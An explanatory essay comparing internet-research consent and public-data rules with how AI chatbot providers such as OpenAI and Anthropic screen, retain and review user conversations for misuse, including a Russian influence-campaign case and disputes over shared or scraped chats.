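# Monitoring Chatbot Conversations for Misuse: Do the Public-Data and Consent Rules of Internet Research Justify It?

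## Studying people's online traces without asking them

Unobtrusive research uses traces or observations of behaviour without interacting with the people studied. On the internet, it usually means collecting posts, comments, search queries or click records that people left for some other purpose. Misuse monitoring is a similar commercial practice in which the company that runs an AI chatbot (the provider) screens conversations or accounts for use that breaks its rules or threatens serious harm. Users did not write those conversations for the provider to inspect, and the provider does not ask their permission when it looks. Internet researchers have argued for some thirty years about when they may study people who never agreed to it. Whether their arguments apply to chatbots depends on the reasons behind them, most of which are older than the internet.

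### From worn floors to search logs

Scholars usually date the method to *Unobtrusive Measures*, a 1966 book by the social scientists Eugene Webb, Donald Campbell, Richard Schwartz and Lee Sechrest. The book criticised questionnaires and interviews because people who know that a researcher is studying them give answers they think respectable or behave in ways they otherwise would not, and the interviewer's manner can influence what they say. Araujo and Neijens write in *Unobtrusive Measures for Media Research* (2021) that Elton Mayo's Hawthorne studies, which date from 1924, were among the first to show such effects.

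Webb and his co-authors wanted measures that need no cooperation from the subject and do not disturb the thing measured. Some are physical traces. Wear on the floor tiles in front of a museum exhibit shows how many visitors stop there (erosion), while litter, fingerprints and graffiti build up where people have been (accretion). Others come from archives such as sales figures, voting records and letters, or from simply observing who sits beside whom and how far apart strangers stand. A decade later, *Unobtrusive Measures* (Bouchard, 1976) put measures gathered with hardware in a separate class.

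A digital footprint is the record that a person's online activity leaves, whether or not they meant to leave it. It includes both the restaurant review someone writes and the log of the pages they read beforehand. Ash, Kitchin and Leszczynski (2024), in *Research Ethics in Researching Digital Life*, use "footprint" only for what people produce themselves and call what others capture about them a "data shadow". Passive collection means gathering such records as they arise, without asking the person to do or agree to anything at that moment. Rocha-Silva, Nogueira and Rodrigues (2023), in *Passive data collection on Reddit*, call the people whose posts end up in such a study "unintentional participants".

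Araujo and Neijens point out that the older measures mostly captured a population in aggregate and revealed little about any individual in it. Unlike a worn floor tile, a server log often records who left the trace.

Researchers value these methods mainly because people who don't know they are being observed don't change their behaviour in response, an effect social scientists call "reactivity". *2.3.3 Nonreactive*, a section of *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik's textbook on social research in the digital age, gives the example of people who behave more generously in a laboratory than outside it. It also describes a 2014 study that used racist terms in search queries to compare racial animus across regions of the United States, which a survey would struggle to measure. Rocha-Silva and colleagues set out to interview people about digital dating abuse, which means controlling or threatening a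 partner by phone or online, but found that interviewees played down what they had done. So they turned to posts that members of a Reddit forum for long-distance couples had already written. People are not always candid even when they don't know they are being observed; Salganik quotes an interviewee who had plenty of problems but said "I'm just not putting them on Facebook".

Using existing posts also appeals to researchers because the samples can be large. *Facebook as a Research Tool for the Social Sciences* (Kosinski, Matz and colleagues, 2015) cites some estimates that 85% of psychological studies rely entirely on undergraduates. Recruiting a wider public is slow. Rocha-Silva and colleagues mention a team that posted its survey 279 times on Reddit and had 75 completed responses after 15 days. A researcher who collects existing posts doesn't have to recruit anyone, and Reddit had 430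 million active users in a single month of 2022.

### Consent and the ethics board

A person gives informed consent by agreeing to take part in research that the researcher has explained, that they understand, and that they are free to refuse. In the United States the idea rests on the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979. One of the abuses behind it was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed the course of syphilis in poor black men and withheld effective treatment. *Read the Belmont Report*, the online edition from the US Department of Health and Human Services, contains three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. The duty to obtain consent follows from this principle. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits, and the commission counted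 legal, social and economic harm among the risks. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. The commission warned especially against choosing groups such as welfare patients or prisoners because they are easy to recruit.

An ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board) applies these principles to a particular study by reviewing the plan before work starts and judging whether the expected benefit justifies the risk. If the study meets set conditions, the board can grant a waiver of consent, which allows researchers to proceed without participants' consent. American boards work under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, and their decisions depend heavily on how that rule defines private information.

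Review boards disagree about how to treat online traces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* describes a 2019 study of boards at 77 US institutions. Researchers asked how the boards would handle a plan to scrape readers' comments and usernames from newspaper websites, without telling the commenters and in breach of the terms of service. A third of respondents expected their board to require full review, 21% expected expedited review, and 18% expected an exemption. The other 28% thought the plan was not human subjects research. Only a quarter of the boards felt prepared to judge big-data projects.

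### The argument in four premises

Put as strongly as its defenders allow, the case for studying online traces without consent goes like this.

1. **The material is public.** Kosinski and colleagues liken the mining of public profiles to archival research in history or literature, fields that rarely have rules for protecting human subjects. Others compare an open website to a public park, where a researcher may watch passers-by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement in the United States that researchers need no individual consent for publicly available data such as public posts on X. This is the public-domain rule, which has nothing to do with the "public domain" of copyright law.

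2. **Consent from everyone is unrealistic.** A data set may cover hundreds of thousands of people, and Ash and colleagues accept that tracking them all down is generally impossible. Shilton, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Excavating Awareness and Power in Data Science*, add an awkward twist: to reach people and ask them, a researcher may have to collect still more personal data about them.

3. **Observation without interaction carries little risk.** The researcher asks no intrusive questions and changes nothing in anyone's day. Ethics boards often reason this way. They frequently exempt scraped or purchased data from consent requirements, on the assumption that analysing public data creates no new risk. Shilton and colleagues, who report this, think the assumption false.

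4. **The knowledge is worth having.** Passive collection on Reddit has let researchers study suicidal thoughts during the pandemic and men's accounts of violence by their partners, subjects that few people discuss freely with a stranger. Gosling (2014) judged that the opportunities of psychological research online "far outweigh the costs".

Therefore a researcher may collect and analyse the material without asking.

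The premises depend on each other. The difficulty of asking people for consent does not by itself justify proceeding without it. It matters only when consent already seems unnecessary because the data are public and the risk is low. The difficulty is also easy to exaggerate. Kosinski's own group ran myPersonality, a Facebook application that offered psychological tests, and over two million participants, about 30% of the total, volunteered their profiles when asked. Researchers can get consent at scale when they have something to offer and a way to reach people.

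Kosinski and colleagues would drop the consent requirement only under four conditions: it is reasonable to assume that people knowingly made the data public; the researcher anonymises the data after collection and never tries to reverse this; the researcher has no contact with the people in the sample; and the published work contains nothing attributable to a single individual, including snippets of text. If any condition fails, they want an ethics board to review the study closely.

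In 2016, a Danish researcher released data scraped from nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including usernames and answers to questions about sex and personality, and defended the release by saying the data were already public. Even if they were, the release would fail the tests of anonymity and of publishing nothing attributable. The strong version of the argument depends heavily on restraint after collection, perhaps more than on the data being public. Hewson (2016), in *Ethics Issues in Digital Methods Research*, nonetheless identifies the line between "private" and "in the public domain" as a prominent issue in the debate over using such traces without consent.

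### The same argument for chatbots

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to romance scammers, among others. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), several account holders had used the chatbot alongside social media accounts to commit crimes while posing as a dating agency, law firms or US officials. This is ordinary misuse monitoring, and few people will object to the bans. But a company can hardly find such users through their conversations without examining what people type. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* notes that OpenAI's privacy policy covers using prompts to "prevent fraud, illegal activity, or misuse".

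The research argument has a ready parallel.

| Premise | Internet research | Chatbot monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Access | People posted the material where anyone can read it. | Users typed the material into the provider's own service, under a policy that mentions monitoring. |
| Consent | Nobody can trace and ask every poster. | Nobody can ask every user before every check, and a scammer would refuse. |
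| Risk | The researcher watches and makes no contact. | Software does the first pass, and most users never hear about it. |
| Value | The findings add to knowledge. | The provider stops fraud and perhaps violence. |
| Conclusion | The researcher may study the material without asking. | The provider may screen the material without asking. |

The right-hand column is a reconstruction, because in *Transparency & content moderation* OpenAI appeals to its terms and privacy policy, not to research ethics. Still, the parallel has some merit, and there is a precedent for it on consent. Ash and colleagues report the view that nobody can reasonably expect a researcher to seek consent from a terrorist organisation such as ISIS before studying its activity online. They allow that covert observation may be defensible when the activity is illegal and announcing the study would make it impossible, but the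 researcher must then give the ethics board a strong justification. The other half of the consent premise is weaker for chatbots than for research, because a provider can ask every account holder a question at the next login, while a researcher can't do that with an anonymous poster who left the forum years ago.

On access, the parallel between public online data and chatbot conversations works only if the claim that anyone can read the material is replaced with the different claim that the provider already has it.

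Chatbot providers also differ from academic researchers, who usually have no power over the accounts of the people whose posts they read and usually answer to an ethics board. A provider holds the conversations and both writes and enforces the rules. Its monitoring also fits poorly into the Belmont scheme, because the Belmont Report defines research as activity designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a provider looking for romance scammers is trying to catch them. The comparison with internet research includes no substitute for the ethics board, which checks the collector's own opinion of the risk.

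Chatbot conversations also differ from social media posts. A public Reddit comment has an audience as soon as someone posts it, and people on social media tailor what they write to the audience they imagine. A chatbot conversation typically involves one person writing to a machine. It is also attached to an account, and OpenAI's reviewers may look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time.

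Research and misuse screening differ most in what the collector may do to the person afterwards. The strong argument for research depends on researchers promising not to contact people, name them or quote them in a way that can be traced to them. Screening for misuse is designed to find a particular account and act on it, so it breaks those promises. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists actions the company may take, from disabling the account and banning the user's other accounts to notifying the police.

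### Three activities called monitoring

How wide the gap is in a given case depends on what the provider is doing, because "monitoring" covers three activities.

Aggregate usage analysis counts what people do across many conversations, such as what share concern homework or computer code. The provider reports totals and takes no action against anyone. This closely resembles unobtrusive research. The premises about risk and value apply almost unchanged, provided that nobody can identify a person from the totals, but the premise that the material is public does not apply.

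Screening individual accounts starts from the same conversations but ends with a decision about a particular user. An automated system flags conversations or accounts that may need action or human review, and the provider may then warn the user, restrict the account or close it. OpenAI lets users appeal. An anonymised study of Reddit posts needs no appeals procedure because the researchers make no decisions about the individual people who wrote them.

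A referral to the authorities gives the police or another public body information about a user, and it is proactive when the provider makes it without a request from them. OpenAI describes notifying law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". These referrals expose the user to legal harm, which the Belmont commission listed among the risks of research, but they also have the greatest possible benefit, since they may save a life. An argument that starts from the premise that watching is harmless is of little use in weighing that harm against that benefit. OpenAI investigates only a limited subset of cases in depth, but the flagged conversations among them come from the same automated screening that ordinary conversations pass through.

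## How providers screen conversations for misuse

A ChatGPT user might ask about weaknesses in a particular company's software and, days later in a new conversation, about remote access to computers. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters much the same example in a briefing, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Either question might come from a student or from someone the company has hired to test its defences, but the two together might be the start of a cyberattack. To tell these cases apart, a provider has to store the conversations, sort them with software, link them and eventually let a person read them.

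### From the message to a decision

To screen conversations, a provider first stores the user's prompt, the model's answer and any uploaded files, together with a record of the account they came from. The provider of a consumer chatbot would keep most of this even without misuse monitoring, because users expect to find their old conversations when they return. Businesses often use the same models through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests, and the provider may not need to keep a history for them. OpenAI therefore creates "abuse monitoring logs" of API use. It tells developers that these logs can contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as the results of automated checks.

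Automated systems then examine what the user wrote and how the account behaves. OpenAI's April 2026 description of the process lists classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models that work through a case in steps, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. These tools flag conversations that may break a rule and so may justify action on the account. OpenAI separately trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone commit violence, but a refusal only changes the answer the user gets.

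Neither question in the example would look alarming by itself, so screening depends heavily on comparing each one with the messages around it, the user's other conversations, and any pattern over time. OpenAI divides this work between software and human reviewers, but doesn't say how far back either may look.

If the signals seem serious enough, the system flags the conversation or the whole account. A flag is only a guess by software, but it can have consequences before anyone checks it. When Anthropic's systems flag a consumer's chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The scores can therefore outlast the text by five years, and nobody can check them against the text once it is deleted.

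Next, trained reviewers at OpenAI read the flagged exchange in that wider context. They have limited access, work inside secure systems, and have confidentiality obligations. OpenAI uses human reviewers because software may detect a worrying signal without fully accounting for intent or nuance. A reviewer who sees that the student mentioned a homework assignment three messages earlier would presumably close the case.

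Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes similar limits for businesses that use its most capable models. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a flag can give a small group of approved reviewers access. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each time they access the conversations.

The reviewer may dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a violation or pass it on for closer examination. For violations that warrant a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately and tries to detect and stop new accounts by the same person. In its April description, OpenAI says little about milder measures such as warnings or temporary restrictions. In cases that suggest serious real-world harm, staff assess the risk against structured criteria, and the company may then report the user to the police. If the system and the reviewers detect possible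 signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parents, but it gives them only what they need to support the child and doesn't show them the conversation.

### Why single messages are not enough

The comparison step causes most of the conflict over privacy, because a provider can compare a conversation only with data it has kept. Software can check a single request as it arrives and then discard it. OpenAI has done this for customers with zero data retention, an arrangement for approved businesses under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that these checks evaluate each interaction individually, while some serious risks may become visible only across several.

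Anthropic gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping the model will answer one. It also says that state-sponsored espionage and data extortion can involve many requests that each look unremarkable. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of a business customer's login details, which the company may notice only because traffic on the account stops looking normal. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an operation targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

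There is some reason to believe the companies about this. Anthropic expected its retention rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", according to an August 2026 risk report quoted by Axios. A company that only wanted to please its customers would not have adopted the rule. OpenAI, which has tried to win the same customers by promising not to keep their data, agrees that single requests don't reveal everything. However, Anthropic supports its rule with examples but doesn't count the attacks it caught only because it had kept the data.

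The reasoning also doesn't justify any particular retention period. A longer record always allows more comparisons, so a provider that accepts the argument for keeping conversations for 30 days will find it hard to use the same argument to rule out 60. The provider also can't simply remove identities, as careful internet researchers do, because the comparison depends on knowing which conversations belong together.

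### How long providers keep conversations

Anthropic publishes separate data retention periods for consumers and businesses. The business periods are in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and in its technical guide for developers, *API and data retention*. OpenAI's developer documentation covers business use of its API. These are the main periods as of early December 2026.

| User | Ordinary conversations | Exceptions for safety |
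|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Erased from storage within 30 days after the user deletes them; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Flagged text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Business use of the Claude API, standard terms | Up to 30 days | Flagged text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Claude API with the older form of zero data retention | Not kept after the answer | Flagged text up to 2 years |
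| Business use of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors, by default | 30 days | Flagged text up to 2 years |
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Up to 30 days in the monitoring logs | Longer where reasonably necessary to protect the service or others |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Not kept in the monitoring logs | Images that may show child sexual abuse |

Zero data retention thus still lets providers keep some data. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers who have it. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them, because the law requires it to report such material. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify those customers in writing, and can then keep the content that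 its classifiers flag and have people read it.

Consumers can't get zero retention. Axios reports that OpenAI's version doesn't apply to the Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule for businesses, it didn't change its consumer plans because it was already keeping those conversations.

A court order can also override a provider's published retention periods. In the copyright suit that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased themselves. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* recounts the episode and reports OpenAI's statement that the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because the company had never held their data.

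Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on June 9, 2026, with the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is open only to approved partners. Businesses with zero-retention agreements had to turn on storage to use either model. Many declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, would not run its verified tests because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic extended the rule to version 5.1 on August 31 and to version 5.2 on November 9, according to its *Covered Models*.

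Meanwhile, Anthropic loosened its data retention rule in two stages. In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets a business keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Until EFS was ready, it offered eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models, though real-time classifiers still checked their traffic. In late November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, Pogorelec reported that EFS was in public beta. OpenAI has developed a comparable system, Private Safety Processing.

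Under EFS, Anthropic's software still analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report without any prompts or responses, and the customer's own security team investigates. If a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages on its cloud, Amazon or Google runs the safeguards and the data stay in that company's environment. Monitoring and storage therefore continue, and the main change is that Anthropic's staff no longer need to see the text. Employees gain some privacy from Anthropic, but someone at their own firm now follows up any flag.

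The 30-day rule remains the default for businesses that don't set up EFS. Anthropic may also keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under a zero-retention arrangement, according to its technical guide. That provision has no exception for EFS, which seems inconsistent with the promise that the data stay with the customer.

Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including large banks, that objected to the original rule and could switch to another provider, while people with free accounts have had no comparable say.

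### A Russian influence campaign

On August 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how its investigators connected the accounts to a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, which gave an address in Israel.

The inquiry began with AI-generated social media posts. OpenAI doesn't say whether its staff first found them on the platforms or in the conversations that produced them. The operators asked ChatGPT in Russian for comments, mostly in English, that promoted the institute's articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also told it to hide signs that the writers were Russian. One operator produced German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made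 logos for a dozen channels aimed at several countries and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian.

Some of this would look suspicious to any reader, but a request to write a LinkedIn post about a think tank's latest article is ordinary office work. Much of the evidence that it was part of a deception came from outside the chats. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Investigators sampled 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong name. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another article called Germany's former governing parties the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call such an alliance a "traffic-light coalition", and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related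 languages, so the author had probably written in a Slavic language and used machine translation. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia.

OpenAI's models had not written the website's articles or country reports, so someone who looked only at the conversations would have seen the advertising and missed most of the operation. Conversations sometimes reveal more. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a different campaign, which used fabricated American and Chinese immigrant personas. The operators had ChatGPT write and polish their internal work reports, which revealed what they were worried about.

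In the August case, OpenAI banned the accounts and published its findings. It judged the campaign's immediate impact to be limited. Typical posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Banning the accounts could not remove the website or the channels, which OpenAI does not control.

The copied articles were public in the sense that internet researchers mean, and anyone with a search engine could have compared them with the originals. Connecting the posts to a group of people writing in Russian required access to private conversations, and readers must take that connection on trust.

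### What outsiders cannot check

In its write-up of the Russian campaign, OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts it banned or reproduce the operators' prompts. It also doesn't explain how investigators matched the posts to the accounts, so an outsider can't test the judgement that the accounts "very likely" came from Russia. OpenAI says it couldn't establish how the operators were related to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions.

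The everyday process is harder still to judge because OpenAI's April description doesn't include figures for how many conversations its systems flag, how many a person reads, or how many of those turn out to be harmless. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether human review corrects the software's mistakes or mostly confirms them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticized both companies for not disclosing the specific criteria by which they call something unsafe or a cyberattack, and for not publishing independent audits of their new systems for business customers. OpenAI has since published a technical paper about its system.

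The same article distinguishes between employees reading a conversation and software reading it, which both companies' announcements tend to blur. A company can keep a promise that no employee can see a conversation while its software reads all of it, as pattern detection requires. Anthropic offers eligible business customers audit logs of access to their data, so they can check part of the access by people. Its page on consumer retention mentions no such log, so a person with a free account has no obvious way to find out whether anyone has read their chats.

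## What makes online material public, and whether a chat qualifies

The public-domain rule depends on what counts as openly accessible. Regulators and professional bodies have chosen different tests for this, and the same post can pass one and fail another. A chatbot conversation is hard to classify under any of them because a company holds a copy, other users can't see it, and the person who wrote it can publish it with a click or two.

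### Access, expectation and intention

The US Common Rule recognises two kinds of private information. The first is information about behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording. The second is information that a person gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect will not become public, such as a medical record. Colorado College's *Public and Private Behavior* points out that the definition does not mention whether the place is public or private. A quiet talk on a park bench could therefore count as private.

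The Common Rule also exempts research that reuses existing information if it is "publicly available". The exemption covers "identifiable private information", some of which could also be publicly available, such as a leaked medical record. The regulation doesn't define "publicly available", so ethics boards have to decide what qualifies.

In March 2013 SACHRP, a committee that advises the US Department of Health and Human Services on research with human subjects, approved recommendations that HHS still publishes. The committee wrote that researchers should consider information people intentionally post on the internet to be public unless the law, the site's privacy policy or its terms of service indicate otherwise. For online behaviour, it preferred to define an activity as public if any internet user may lawfully see it without special permission. It extended this definition to posts on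 Facebook or LinkedIn that every account holder can see. It said "publicly available" data sets could mean those free to anybody with a computer, those open to anybody who pays, or those open to anybody who accepts a use agreement, but it didn't choose between these meanings.

The committee was wary of relying on what users believe. It warned that a person's expectation of privacy is not always reasonable, and that archiving something online is itself a way of recording it. But it also thought that the duty to avoid harm might favour caution when someone posted embarrassing material, mistakenly believing that only a few people would see it.

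The British Psychological Society gives more weight to what people expect. Its code of research ethics limits observation without consent to situations where people would expect strangers to observe them. Its guidelines on internet-mediated research apply the same idea online, but allow some undisclosed observation where the scientific or social value is high enough. The Association of Internet Researchers noted in its 2012 guidelines that people may speak in public spaces and still strongly expect privacy. It asked researchers to judge each case rather than apply a fixed test, and to take more care the more vulnerable the people are.

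European data protection law considers whether the person intended to make the data public. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sex life, but makes an exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". Anyone relying on this exception still needs a separate legal basis for using the data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice read the exception narrowly in a case between Meta and the German competition authority. It held that people do not manifestly make information public by entering it into a website or app unless they have explicitly chosen beforehand, for instance in their settings, to make it accessible to an unlimited number of people.

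These tests often give the same result. A newspaper column passes all of them, and a diary in a locked drawer fails them all. But anyone may be able to read a divorce file at the courthouse, and the spouses may know this, although neither chose to publish it. Someone who misunderstands a privacy setting can expose a post to the whole internet without expecting or intending to. Researchers who defend a project by saying that "the data are public" usually mean that they could access them, while their critics are usually talking about what the people involved expected or intended.

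### Two disputes over "already public" data

In September 2008 a group of sociologists released the first part of "Tastes, Ties, and Time", a data set built from the Facebook profiles of all 1,640 first-year students at an unnamed American college. It recorded their friendships, subjects of study, and favourite books, films and music. Facebook and the college had agreed to the project and an ethics board had approved it, but nobody had asked the students. The team removed the names and made anyone who wanted the data promise not to identify the students.

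Michael Zimmer, who studies privacy and research ethics, soon identified the college as Harvard without opening the data. He used clues from the published codebook and the team's descriptions, including the names of some unusual degree subjects. The codebook also showed that several countries had only one student each in the class, so anyone who knew the college had a good chance of finding those students.

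A member of the team replied that the data set contained almost nothing that wasn't already on Facebook. In *"But the data is already public"* (2010), Zimmer argued that this might not be true. The research assistants who downloaded the profiles had accounts in the college's own Facebook network. At that time a student could show a profile to the network and hide it from everyone else, so the assistants may have collected pages that a stranger couldn't have opened. If so, the defence fails because some of the data wasn't publicly accessible, regardless of what the students expected.

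The OkCupid data released in 2016 are harder to classify as public or private, because the HHS committee's recommendations support both. OkCupid let users hide their profiles from people who had not logged in, but anyone could create an account and look. Under the committee's advice on social networks, what every account holder can see is public behaviour. But the committee also wrote that data are clearly private to the extent that a site's terms preclude research use, and OkCupid said that the scraping broke its terms.

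The rules are clearer about what the researcher did next. Research on public behaviour loses its exemption from review if the researcher records it in identifiable form and disclosure could expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, employment or reputation. The file linked usernames to answers about sex, which fits that description well. The researcher had posted it on the Open Science Framework, a site for sharing research materials. The site removed the file after OkCupid complained that it infringed copyright in the questionnaire, although the main objection was about the people who had answered.

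### What people who post in public expect

For *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018), Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About three in five had not known that researchers use public tweets, and nearly two thirds thought researchers should not be able to use them without permission.

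Whether respondents objected depended on who was doing the research, what it was about and how the results would appear. They were less comfortable with a study of their entire Twitter history than with the use of a single tweet. The sample was small and consisted of people who do online tasks for money, so the percentages may not hold for Twitter users in general. A survey question may also prompt an objection that the person would never otherwise have thought of. Still, although Twitter was about as open as a social network gets, most of these users did not think its openness alone justified using their tweets for research.

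It is unclear how much a mistaken expectation of privacy should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Hudson and Bruckman (2005), who found that people in public chatrooms expected more privacy than the rooms gave them, and cites several studies in which ordinary users poorly understood how websites track them. If an expectation is reasonable only when it matches actual practice, a company can eliminate any reasonable expectation of privacy by monitoring everyone and saying so. But if whatever users believe counts as reasonable, their protection depends on their staying ignorant. Neither standard seems right, and researchers can't tell from the Common Rule's word "reasonably" how to avoid both.

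### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, thinks it is a mistake to look for a single line between public and private. According to her theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information moves by the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Five parameters describe any such movement:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
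- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition on which it moves, such as confidentiality, payment or a court order.

A patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem, and the doctor tells a specialist who will treat it. If the doctor told the patient's employer instead, only the recipient would change, but almost everyone would call it a breach. The Facebook case looks similar. The data set listed the same favourite films as the students' profiles, but the recipients had changed from classmates to anyone the sociologists approved. A profile that its owner could edit or delete had also become a permanent record. OkCupid users had answered intimate questions so the site could match them with partners.

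The encyclopedia reports that Zimmer (2018) applied the theory to research on publicly available data. In a related argument, Fiesler and colleagues (2024) say that researchers who justify mass collection from Reddit by the site's openness should also consider each community's norms and the harm of taking posts out of that community.

Defenders of open research reply that speech anyone can read must stay open to study, whatever its authors expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that White (2002) objected to human-subjects rules because they limit the freedom of the arts and humanities, and that the American Historical Association wanted oral history explicitly exempted from ethics review. A stricter rule would also benefit people with something to hide, such as the operators of the Russian influence campaign, who surely did not expect anyone to check their think tank's articles.

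A further, theoretical objection is that the theory takes its norms from existing practice, so it has little to offer in a new setting with no settled practice and may protect a bad habit in an old one. Nissenbaum answers that a new flow of information can be legitimate if it serves the purposes of the setting and wider moral and political values better than the old one did. That is sensible, but it requires much of the judgement that researchers can skip under a simple rule about accessible material.

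The defenders are right about politicians, institutions and anyone who publishes to persuade. Their case is weaker for an eighteen-year-old's list of favourite films. In both cases, their argument depends on strangers already being able to read the material, so it doesn't support studying material that only its author and one company could see.

### An ordinary conversation

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to word a message to an estranged brother and mentions the brother's drinking. No other user can open that conversation. One of the cruder rules the HHS committee considered would treat any venue as public if people can join without a third party's approval. Anyone can open a ChatGPT account, but the account gives them access to the software, not to what other people have typed.

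The Common Rule's definition of private information covers behavior that people reasonably expect is not being observed or recorded, and information that they gave for a specific purpose and reasonably expect will not become public. Either kind is enough. The message to the brother fits the second kind almost as well as a medical record does, and in a survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of users called their chatbot conversations sensitive. The first kind is harder to apply, because a user who sees old conversations listed down the side of the screen can hardly expect that nothing is recording them. But researchers could make that argument about nearly everything people do online, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because websites routinely log it.

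The user also hasn't manifestly made anything public in the European sense, because the Court of Justice said that typing into an app is not enough. In Nissenbaum's terms, the user is the sender, the provider's system is the recipient, and the user sends the information on the condition that the provider uses it to produce an answer and run the service. The brother is also a subject of the information, although he may never have used a chatbot.

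OpenAI takes the same view when outsiders want the conversations. In December 2025 it opposed giving 20 million of them to the *New York Times* and other plaintiffs in the copyright litigation. OpenAI (2025) told the court that all parties agreed the logs held a massive amount of "inherently private" information. People use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money, and the company argued that these details would remain in the text even if names and account numbers were deleted.

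OpenAI had an interest in handing over as little as possible, but the *Times* had been just as protective of its own staff's AI conversations. It claimed reporters' privilege over them, and the court refused to make it produce them.

### Shared links and scraped conversations

A ChatGPT user can turn a conversation into a web page and send out the link. In 2025 the sharing menu also had a box that made the chat "discoverable", with smaller text explaining that it could then appear in web searches. At the end of July *Fast Company* reported that a Google search brought up nearly 4,500 of these conversations, some of them very personal. OpenAI quickly withdrew the option, saying that it gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and worked to remove the pages from search results, but others had already made copies. *404 Media* reported in August that a researcher had scraped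 nearly 100,000 shared conversations.

Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had even less warning. *Forbes* found in August 2025 that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. People had pressed a share button without any notice that search engines would list the shared conversations.

| Test | Ordinary chat | Link sent to a friend | Link in a search engine |
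|---|---|---|---|
| Access: can any stranger read it? | No | Only with the address | Yes |
| Expectation: would the user expect strangers to read it? | No | Probably not | Depends on what the user understood |
| Intention: did the user choose to publish it? | No | To the friend only | Arguably, if the user ticked the box knowingly; not with Grok |
| Contextual integrity: do the norms of the setting allow a stranger to study it? | No | No | Doubtful, unless the user meant it for a general audience |

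The ticked box is the hardest of these cases. It looks like the explicit choice in the settings that the Court of Justice had in mind, and some people certainly wanted others to see a clever prompt or a funny answer. But many of the conversations covered matters that few people would knowingly share with strangers, and OpenAI concluded that some users had shared by mistake. A researcher with a page from the index cannot tell whether the user meant to publish it or ticked the box without reading the line below it.

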